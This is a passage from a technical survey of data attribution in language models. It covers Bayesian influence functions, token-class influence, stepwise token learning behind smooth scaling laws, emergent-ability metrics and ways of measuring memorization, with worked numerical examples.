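In the experiments with invented facts, researchers knew which documents held the answer. No one knows this for the web text used in pretraining, so researchers estimate influence between tokens and check whether the patterns make sense. Much of this work uses the Bayesian influence function (BIF), the covariance-based method from Kreer and colleagues.

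### How the Bayesian influence function works

The procedure starts from a trained model with parameters $\theta^*$ and takes a long random walk around it:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla \bar L_k(\theta_k)+\gamma\,(\theta_k-\theta^*)\Big)+\text{noise}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\nabla\bar L_k$ is the average gradient on a random batch of training text. $n\beta$ sets the weight of the training data, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly each step pulls back toward the original model. Each step produces a slightly altered copy of the model that still does fairly well on the training data.

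Each copy then reads all the texts of interest, and the researchers record its loss on every token. This invented example uses four copies:

| Loss on | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Covariance with "three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "three" | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | – |
| "3" | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| "the" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The influence of token $a$ on token $b$ is the negative covariance of their losses:

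$$\text{BIF}(a,b)=-\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_a(\theta),\,\ell_b(\theta)\big)$$

The covariance measures influence because extra weight on a token changes where the walk spends its time. If "three" counts for more in training, the walk spends more time at copies that predict "three" well. Those copies also tend to predict "3" well, so the average loss on "3" falls. A negative BIF therefore means that training on one token helps with the other. For their examples, Kreer and colleagues instead use the correlation, which is positive when training helps and is 0.95 for "three" and "3". From here on, positive influence means that training on one token helps with the other.

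The covariance is closely related to the gradient formula. Close to $\theta^*$, a token's loss changes by about $g\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $g$ is its gradient. If the copies scatter around $\theta^*$ in a bell curve with covariance matrix $(H+\gamma\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1}$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_a,\ell_b)\approx g_a^{\top}(H+\gamma\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1}g_b$$

This is one cell of the earlier influence table, with $\gamma$ as the small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The full covariance also includes curvature effects that the gradients do not capture. Kreer and colleagues point out that the bell-curve assumption fails for neural networks, so the formula explains why the two methods are similar but doesn't guarantee that they agree.

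### Every pair at once, and the cost

After the walk, each token has a list of losses, and comparing any two lists takes only simple arithmetic. If 400 training sequences and 18 queries each have 150 tokens, we can compare all 162 million pairs of training and query tokens without computing per-token gradients.

The "ghost dot-product" also fills in a large table with little compute, but it scores positions. The BIF compares the losses themselves, so it is closer to the score for erasing a token as a target. Kreer and colleagues say that EK-FAC could in principle produce the same kind of table, but that a simple implementation would need far too much memory.

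Most of the BIF's computation goes into running the texts through every altered copy of the model. Kreer and colleagues used 5,000 copies for their main language examples and 2,000 for a speed test on Pythia, a family of open language models. EK-FAC instead needs a lot of computing resources at the start, when it estimates the curvature. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the stored estimate took up 41 GiB.

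With 400 sequences and 18 queries, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested, and the two used similar amounts of GPU memory. EK-FAC can reuse its curvature estimate across queries, so it becomes the better choice when there are many. EK-FAC was also about five times faster on an image model with 2 million parameters.

Kreer and colleagues tested accuracy separately from speed, by retraining models, but only on whole examples. On a small image classifier, the BIF predicted the effects of removing images about as well as EK-FAC. For language, they fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter Pythia model on random halves of 4,096 sequences and measured the average loss on each of 256 other sequences. The linear datamodeling score was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the plain dot product and 0.110 for the BIF, even after a wide search for good settings. The standard deviations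 were about as large as the differences between methods. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling language models well and expect better samplers to close it.

The method's main appeal is its table of token pairs, but no retraining test covered single tokens. The evidence for its accuracy comes from images and from sequences of 1,024 tokens.

### Word pairs in Pythia-2.8B

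Kreer and colleagues computed token correlations in the 2.8-billion-parameter model for text from the Pile, its training data. Strongly correlated pairs included "She" and its French translation "elle", and the numeral "3" and the word "three", as well as synonyms and alternate spellings. The token "objectives" was correlated with "goals", "motives" and the first part of "Maximizing".

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because noise would pair tokens at random and wouldn't repeatedly match them with their translations. Noise could still produce high correlations. Neighboring copies on the walk resemble each other, so 5,000 copies contain less information than 5,000 independent ones. If they contained only as much information as 100 independent copies, correlations between unrelated tokens would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the highest of a million would be almost 0.5.

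Kreer and colleagues show more examples and describe them as consistently interpretable, but they don't count how often a token's strongest partner is related to it in meaning, so it is harder to say how typical the pairs are. Readers can also find a connection between many pairs of words after seeing them side by side. A better test would draw tokens at random and ask people to tell each token's real partner from a few decoys.

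A sensible pair also doesn't prove a causal effect. "She" and "elle" might be correlated because the model uses some of the same parameters for both. In that case, more training on one would probably help with the other, but the French text may not have taught the model anything about English that it hadn't already learned from English text. A method that only measured similarity of meaning would find the same pair.

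For a picture of a lemon, some of the training images with strong influence were of oranges. The BIF estimated that training on oranges helped the model recognize the lemon, while EK-FAC estimated that it hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, since oranges might help a model recognize fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. This explanation is plausible, but we can't tell by looking at the oranges which effect would be larger if someone removed them from the training data.

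Schoenegger and Roth found that gradients, internal activations, text embeddings and word overlap generally rank the same training data quite differently. Their survey of individual cases suggests that shared words and prompt-format quirks explain some of the agreement between rankings. Two methods can therefore produce reasonable-looking examples but disagree about most of the data.

### Averaging over classes of tokens

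Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, avoided the problem of selected examples by averaging influence over whole classes of tokens. They computed correlations between all pairs of tokens in 600 short sequences, using checkpoints from the training of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They then sorted the tokens into six classes:

| Class | Tokens in it |
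|---|---|
| Word part | Pieces of a word other than its ending |
| Word end | The last piece of a word made of several tokens |
| Formatting | Line breaks and repeated characters |
| Left delimiter | Opening brackets and similar marks |
| Right delimiter | Closing brackets and similar marks |
| Induction pattern | A token that follows the same token as it did earlier in the text |

A token can belong to several classes or to none. For each pair of classes, Lee and colleagues averaged the influence over all pairs of tokens, leaving out pairs of identical tokens because their correlations can be misleadingly high.

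Researchers can also pool influence by token class instead of scoring single tokens or whole sequences. A document score adds up cells from one document, whereas a class score averages cells for the same type of token across many documents. A class score can show that learning to close brackets interferes with learning to open them, which no document score could show because most documents contain both. However, it can't be used to identify which document was responsible. Averaging also makes weak effects easier to see if the researcher has chosen classes whose members behave alike.

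To check the classes, Lee and colleagues predicted each token's class from the 30 tokens with the strongest influence. By the end of training, the predictions were better than chance for all six classes, which is more systematic evidence than a display of word pairs. However, they chose the sampling settings for their main results based on performance on this same task, which may make the classes look somewhat more distinct. They report that other settings gave similar overall patterns.

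### Influence that changes sign during training

Very early on, training on left delimiters made right delimiters easier to predict, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed, with each making the other harder to predict. A likely reason is that the model first learns where brackets tend to occur and later has to tell opening brackets from closing ones.

Lee and colleagues had seen the same kind of reversal in a tiny network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Here they retrained the network without "dog", and the measured losses rose and fell much as the BIF had predicted. This supports the idea that influence changes during training, but it doesn't check the token scores, because the test used whole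 examples in a very simple network.

A method that adds up influence over training can hide these reversals. TracIn sums over checkpoints, so an example that helps early and hurts later could have a score near zero. As Lee and colleagues note, that total may still be a fair estimate of the overall effect. It would mislead someone who wanted to know when the example mattered.

Class averages can also hide differences in sign. Lee and colleagues split the delimiters into left and right parentheses, square brackets, curly brackets and angle brackets. As training went on, left and right brackets of the same type came to help each other, except for parentheses. In the broader classes, left and right delimiters hurt each other. Both results can hold because the broad average also includes mismatched pairs, such as "[" with "}", and gives the most common brackets the most weight. The invented table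 earlier illustrated the same problem, with opposite signs for matched and crossed pairs.

### Peaks at known stages of learning

The induction class concerns the well-known skill of copying from earlier text. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, the model can predict "Curie" by copying it from the first mention. Parts of the network called induction heads do this, and they develop during a fairly distinct period of training.

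Lee and colleagues predicted that influence would peak in such periods. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the altered copies has the new skill and the rest do not. The covariance then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_a,\ell_b)=\text{average covariance within each group}+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_a\Delta_b$$

Here $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ are the differences in average loss between copies with and without the skill. If the skill lowers both losses by 2, the second term is 1 when half the copies have it, but only 0.19 when 95% do. Two tokens that depend on the same skill should therefore influence each other most while the model is learning it. This prediction comes from an idealized Bayesian account of learning, and Lee and colleagues say its link to ordinary gradient descent is still the main gap in the theory.

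In the Pythia model, influence between induction tokens began to strengthen around step 128, grew for about 30,000 steps and then declined. Lee and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Curt Tigges and others, who found that the copying mechanism in Pythia models begins to form and peaks at about the same times. Some of the early rise may have a cause other than copying, because the induction class includes any repeated pair of tokens, and a model can predict the second word of "of the" from the phrase's frequency alone.

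Lee and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a second experiment. They trained a model of the same size from scratch, saved it every 100 steps, and tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so neither word frequency nor meaning could link them. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply at about the time the induction heads formed, while influence involving the first halves stayed low. This is the best evidence that the BIF can detect a shared skill between tokens that have nothing else in common.

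Another experiment used a 3-million-parameter model to test whether the timing of extra weight on induction tokens matters. Separate runs multiplied the loss on these tokens by four for 500 steps at different points in training. Extra weight in the first 500 steps or so delayed the induction heads or prevented them from forming properly. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference, and from step 4,000 onward it sped up their formation, which happened by about step 5,000 instead of 7,000. The extra weight helped during periods when the BIF between induction tokens was strengthening quickly.

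This intervention acts directly on token losses, so it is much more relevant to token scores than removing a document would be. But it changed a whole class of tokens and measured the development of an attention head, so it doesn't validate the score of any particular pair. All the runs also started from the same initial parameters. None gave extra weight to a different class, and a burst of larger updates on another common type of token might have disrupted early training as well.

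### What to explain: an answer, a word or a choice

So far the comparison has been between ways of pooling the training text. The query also needs a unit, and changing it changes the question. Take the sentence "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", which the model should prefer to the same sentence ending in "herself". In this invented example, three training sentences influence different parts of it:

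| Training sentence | Earlier words | "themselves" | "herself" | Whole sentence | "themselves" minus "herself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The adults left Victoria." | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "The door closed itself." | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "They blamed themselves." | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The first sentence ranks highest for the whole query because it shares the query's subject matter. The second ranks highest for the token "themselves" because training on it makes the model more likely to predict a reflexive pronoun after a verb. Only the third explains why the model produced the plural form.

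Kreer and colleagues used an AI assistant's description of its objective function as a long query and scored 400 training sequences against the whole answer. Neither EK-FAC nor the BIF found sequences obviously connected to it. Much of the BIF score came from periods and from words such as "for", "to" and "my". Kreer and colleagues found single-token queries much easier to interpret, but the search was also easier for those queries, because a token can match any of up to 60,000 tokens in those sequences, while a relevant match for the whole answer had to be among just 400 texts.

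Whole-sentence queries are more useful when the question is about the whole sentence. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* describes a test on a small model trained on literary texts, with the average loss over a generated sentence as the query. Retraining without the 20 to 100 passages ranked highest by the paper's method raised that loss more than retraining without those chosen by TrackStar, BM25 or a text-embedding method. The test covered only four sentences. Averaging the loss suits a question about literary style, which probably shows in many of a sentence's words, but it doesn't identify which words became less likely.

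Scoring each generated token separately multiplies the number of queries, so speed was an early concern. *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long et al., 2024) introduced RapidIn, which compresses each training gradient by a factor of more than 200,000 and stores the results. It can then search them for the sources of a generated text within minutes, more than 6,000 times faster than without this preparation.

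Single-token queries can miss relevant documents, however fast the software, because each query takes the earlier part of the answer as given. Once a model has written "George", the next token "Washington" may be almost certain, so its gradient is small. The documents from which the model learned who the first president was would matter mainly for "George", and a user who clicked on "Washington" could miss them.

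### Tracing a grammatical choice

A contrast between two answers, like the one Sindlinger and colleagues used, leaves out whatever they have in common. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used contrasts to ask how language models learn grammar from sentences that don't contain the construction in question. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, one grammatical ($x^+$) and one not ($x^-$). The query was based on the margin between their log-probabilities:

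$$m=\log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-),\qquad L_{\text{pair}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The words before the first difference have the same probability in both sentences, so they cancel. The query is almost a single-token contrast if the sentences differ only in the last word, but if they differ near the beginning, all the later words still contribute to the query.

This loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already gets right with confidence. Its gradient is the gradient of the margin multiplied by $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 for a margin of 0 and about 0.05 for a margin of 3. This factor works like the $1-p$ factor that suppressed well-learned tokens in the experiments with invented facts. Here it applies to the query, where it helps by directing the search to preferences that are still weak.

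Dai and colleagues trained five 67-million-parameter models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They scored each training sentence as a whole with EK-FAC and scaled the scores so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate. For each phenomenon, they used hand-written rules to exclude sentences that contained the construction, then selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training data. They retrained the models without these 60,000 sentences and tested them on new pairs.

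Removing the chosen sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the queries lowered accuracy less than removing the chosen ones. The effect was also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, and on the others by a median of 0.3.

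The chosen sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the queries than the random ones did, but they were much more similar in structure. For the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the chosen sentences met parts of the construction's rule at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. One of the influential sentences for the "themselves" example was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a plural subject and a reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause that makes the test sentence difficult.

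Some of the largest drops were on phenomena the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the original models were right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the removal may only have shifted the models' reactions to the artificial test sentences. They also didn't check a sample of the influential sentences by hand, so some of those sentences may still contain the excluded constructions.

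The study is still a much stronger test than a display of related words, and it succeeded without any token scores on the training side. Wikipedia sentences are short compared with documents, which limits dilution, and the contrast had already removed most of the irrelevant content from the query. The study does not show which words in the training sentences were responsible for the effect. In the ESPN sentence it was presumably "themselves", but the models were retrained without the entire sentence. Testing this would require keeping the sentence and skipping only the loss on that word.

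## Loss curves and test scores, pooled and by token

Studies of how a model's losses and test scores change with training are relevant to attribution, even though they usually don't compute influence scores. An influence score estimates a change in a loss, and these studies show what makes up a pooled loss.

### Four kinds of token

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, gave an early picture. They took TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The overall loss fell smoothly, but most of the individual losses did not:

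| Loss at the start and end | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| High, then low | 26% |
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High throughout | 11% |
| Low, then high | 12% |

The average therefore combined a clear improvement on about a quarter of the tokens with a worsening on an eighth. The loss on many tokens in the two middle rows also fluctuated without settling. The share of easy tokens was large partly because TinyLlama had already learned from a lot of ordinary text.

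### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

During pretraining, the average loss tends to follow a scaling law,

$$L(a) = k\,a^{-\alpha} + E$$

where $a$ is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $E$ are constants. Every token's loss might follow a curve like this. Or each token's loss might drop abruptly, at a different time from the others. The average alone can't tell us which.

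Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked at the tokens themselves. They fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from a high plateau to a low one:

$$\ell_i(a)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\,\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the final loss on token $i$. The drop in loss has size $\Delta_i$, steepness $\lambda_i$ and midpoint $\tau_i$, which is the learning time. The median drop was about 0.8, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3.

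The rate at which such a loss falls is a pulse, close to zero except around $\tau_i$. To rebuild the average curve, Wang and colleagues lined up all the pulses at their centers and averaged them into one standard pulse, $g$. They then placed a copy of $g$ at every token's learning time and added the copies:

$$-\frac{dL}{da}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

If all pulses have roughly the same shape, the distribution of learning times, $p(\tau)$, determines the shape of the average curve.

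In this invented example, every token's loss drops from 5 to 1 in a single jump, and the share of tokens still waiting to drop halves each time training gets four times longer:

| Training steps | Tokens still at 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 16,000 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 1.5 |

The average follows a perfect power law with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $E = 1$, although no token ever has a loss of 3.

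Wang and colleagues found much the same in real models. Their step-by-step analysis used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. When they sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time, the pulses had very similar shapes in every group, and a given token's loss dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. The reconstruction also worked when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model, in more than 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The models learned common tokens before rare ones and general web text before code.

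The match is close partly because the learning times and the standard pulse both come from curves fitted to the same losses. It still shows that differences in the shape of the drop barely affect the average. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the average depends mainly on timing. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems of ten different lengths, with equal numbers of each. The model learned the short problems first, and its average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law.

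This suggests that attribution is more sensitive to timing for a single-token query than for a pooled one. TracIn, for instance, usually samples only a few checkpoints, and most of the fall in one token's loss could happen between two of them, whereas the loss on a long answer falls more evenly. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Splitting the loss on a single token

A sigmoid can fit only one drop, so it can't show whether a token's loss depends on several things the model learns at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses this question with POLCA, a method that splits each change in a token's loss by direction in parameter space.

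A direction is a particular combination of changes to the parameters. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose a set of directions at right angles to each other, picking those in which the overall loss curved most steeply at successive checkpoints. They then split the change in the loss on a token $x$ between two checkpoints:

$$L(x,\theta_{t+1})-L(x,\theta_t)\approx\sum_b \big(b\cdot\nabla L(x,\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

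Each direction $b$ contributes to the change in a token's loss. Its contribution is how fast the loss rises in that direction multiplied by how far the model moved in it. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Summing one direction's contributions over training gives a loss curve for that direction.

Such curves can have sudden drops that the token's own loss curve lacks. Suppose a token's loss changes as follows (the numbers are invented):

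| Training steps | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Token's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Each direction has one burst of progress, but the total declines steadily.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. They grouped the answer tokens by the shape of their loss curves and checked whether any group consisted mainly of carries:

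| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Token loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in token loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameter | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

"Late" means after step 1,000, when the average loss had leveled off. The ordinary loss curves separated the tokens by digit position but not by whether they involved a carry. Luck is unlikely to explain why POLCA produced a very pure group. It regroups the tokens for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce one, but one of the first two directions already gave a group with 90% carries. The last column calls for more caution, because the breakthrough formula finds the sharpest bend in a curve, however small.

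POLCA also found grammatical groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the labels for these groups partly by hand, so this evidence is weaker than the arithmetic result. They have tested POLCA only on small models.

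The loss on a single token is thus itself a pooled quantity, and the same is true of a single cell in an influence table. If the model takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a training token with gradient $g$, the parameters move by $-\eta g$. With a complete set of directions, POLCA's first-order sum for a query token with gradient $q$ becomes

$$-\eta\sum_b (b\cdot q)(b\cdot g) = -\eta\; q\cdot g$$

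which is the same first-order estimate that TracIn uses. A cell of zero could therefore combine +3 in a direction related to carrying with −3 in another. The finest possible split isn't automatically the most useful one, however. Splitting the loss by individual parameter is finer than splitting it into a few dozen directions, yet it identified carrying less well. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question.

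### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Pooling can also make smooth progress look abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which small models fail and larger ones suddenly succeed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

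Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an answer of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{exact match}=p^L,\qquad \text{average number of wrong tokens}=L(1-p)$$

Exact match gives credit only when every token is correct. For a ten-token answer:

| Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
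| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 0.11 to exact match, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 0.49. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest model would probably score zero, and its later improvement would seem sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the abilities labeled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric. They don't claim that real jumps are impossible.

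### What a smoother metric measures

Part of the dispute is whether the smoother metrics measure the ability in question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that counting wrong tokens rewards answers that merely look right, such as a sum with only its first digit wrong, which would get nearly full marks.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar objection to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The paper compares two models that ignore the question and score 1.5 and 0.75. With four options, a model that is always certain of the first would score 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option a probability of 0.25 would score 0.75. The second score is half the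 first, although neither model has any information about the correct answers.

Partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve either. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reported jumps on three text-generation tasks under metrics that reward partly correct answers, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and a version of ROUGE can change sharply when the token error rate changes only a little, so the jumps on those three tasks don't establish whether the models' underlying performance changed abruptly.

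Averaging over questions can hide progress too. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU by difficulty and scored 56 models. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse and then better, while results on easy ones improved, worsened and improved again. The early trends roughly canceled, so the overall score stayed flat until both were rising, then rose sharply. The sharp rise remained under a continuous metric for MMLU and arithmetic, but not for a set of questions in Persian.

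The outcome may also depend partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, with 200 random seeds per model size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. They measured the highest loss on any token in the answer, which is continuous, unlike exact match, but still reflects the model's worst mistake. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing group, with few in between.

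They found a similar split in a 500-million-parameter model after resetting its final layers and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Much of that split came from whether the model had relearned the multiple-choice format, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a sudden gain in knowledge. But the split appeared in the loss as well as the accuracy, so a hard scoring threshold can't be the whole explanation.

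In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), eight of nine models scored zero on one family of problems and the ninth got every problem right. The paper attributes this apparent jump to exact scoring, based on a comparison with a score that gives credit for each correct field. But the family had only six problems, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would get all six wrong more than half the time.

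### When the whole answer has to be right

Someone who asks for a phone number needs every digit, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Exact match is the right measure in such cases, even if it makes progress look uneven. Average token accuracy can't replace exact match because it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If each of ten tokens is right in 95% of answers, exact match could be as low as 0.50, if every error is in a different answer, or as high as 0.95, if all the errors are in the same 5% of answers. It would be about 0.60 if the errors were independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not.

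Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with 200,000 prompts. A constant, independent error rate did not fit the results well. Accuracy tended to stay near 1 on short tasks before falling on longer ones. They suggest that small errors in attention build up until the model outputs the wrong token. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a sudden fall in accuracy as length increases, and models it by linking the errors at different positions.

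Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead blame the assumption that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong. They argue that long answers depend on a few key tokens. But unequal error rates make little difference by themselves. If 5 tokens in a 100-token answer are each right 90% of the time and the rest 99.9%, the whole answer is right 54% of the time, compared with 55% if all the tokens had the same average accuracy. The slower decline they predict depends on key tokens becoming a smaller share of longer answers, which they assume but have not measured.

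Small improvements in accuracy per step matter a great deal for long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with success rate $s$, given a constant and independent accuracy $p$ per step:

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising per-step accuracy $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the task a model can complete half the time from about 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and found that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. It fell further when they inserted wrong answers into the earlier turns. Models that reasoned before answering did not become more error-prone in this way. For the others, accuracy measured after a correct history overstates how well they would do when working from their own earlier answers.

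Averaging the loss over a long answer can nearly hide a serious mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can make a confident error on a text while its average loss comes arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01 at one point in a 1,000-token answer and 0.999 everywhere else. Its average loss is only 0.006, but it would produce the whole answer correctly less than 0.4% of the time. Pooling dilutes influence scores in the same way.

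The sum of the token losses doesn't have this problem, because $e^{-\text{sum}}$ is exactly the probability that the model generates the whole answer when it samples from its own predictions. This holds without assuming that tokens are independent, since each token's probability is conditioned on the earlier tokens. An attribution query about a complete, exact answer should therefore use the summed loss on that answer, as Grosse and colleagues did with the log-probability of a completion.

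The scoring rule also affects removal tests. Suppose removing some documents lowers per-token accuracy on ten-token answers from 0.6 to 0.5, with independent errors. Exact match falls from 0.006 to 0.001, a change that would almost certainly go undetected with 100 test questions. If per-token accuracy instead falls from 0.95 to 0.85, exact match drops from 0.60 to 0.20. Documents that support a weak skill could seem unimportant for this reason alone, so removal test results should include the change in loss alongside exact match.

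## Memorization measured by token and by passage

A language model has memorized a passage if training on it made the model able to reproduce it, or at least unusually good at predicting it. Researchers check whether the model reproduces the passage exactly, calculate how likely it is to do so, or compare the model with others that weren't trained on the passage. These measurements can give conflicting results for the same text, often because one is made on individual tokens and another on the whole passage.

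### Reproducing a passage exactly

The standard test splits a training passage in two, often with 50 tokens in each part. The model receives the first part and continues it by greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token. The passage counts as memorized only if the continuation matches the second part exactly.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no result with the probability $p_z$ that the model generates the second part when it samples from its own predictions. This is the product of the token probabilities, so a single pass through the text is enough to calculate it. Someone who samples $n$ times gets the passage at least once with probability

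$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

The two tests can disagree, as these invented 50-token passages show:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49 near 1, one at 0.001 | All 50 at about 0.87 |
| Mean token loss | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Probability of the whole passage | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tokens that are the model's first choice | 49 | 50 |
| Greedy decoding reproduces it | No | Yes |

Someone sampling from the model would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of generating either passage. Greedy decoding generates B on the first attempt but never generates A, because it chooses a different token at the one unlikely position.

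Hayes and colleagues found a real passage much like A. Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at 49 of the 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token at that position and kept diverging from the text. But sampling had a 16.2% probability of generating the whole passage, so 17 samples would give a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

Greedy decoding can also reproduce passages that sampling would almost never produce. If every token in a 50-token passage had a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding would choose each one, but the whole passage would have a probability of about $2\times10^{-15}$.

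The choice of test can change which model seems to have memorized more. On 10,000 Enron emails, greedy decoding reproduced more passages from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B. But when Hayes and colleagues counted the passages a user would probably get within a given number of samples, the count was higher for GPT-Neo at every number of samples they tried.

### Partial credit and near-copies

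Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, scored each greedy continuation by the share of its 32 tokens that matched the original. Across 20 open models, most scores were close to zero, with a sharp spike at a perfect match. One likely reason is that the model continues from its own output, including any wrong tokens. The score also compares the texts position by position, so a single extra token can misalign everything after it.

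A better way to handle passages like A is to count near-copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, added up the probabilities of likely continuations within five token edits of the original. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, they tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

| Share of passages memorized | Exact match | Up to five edits |
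|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

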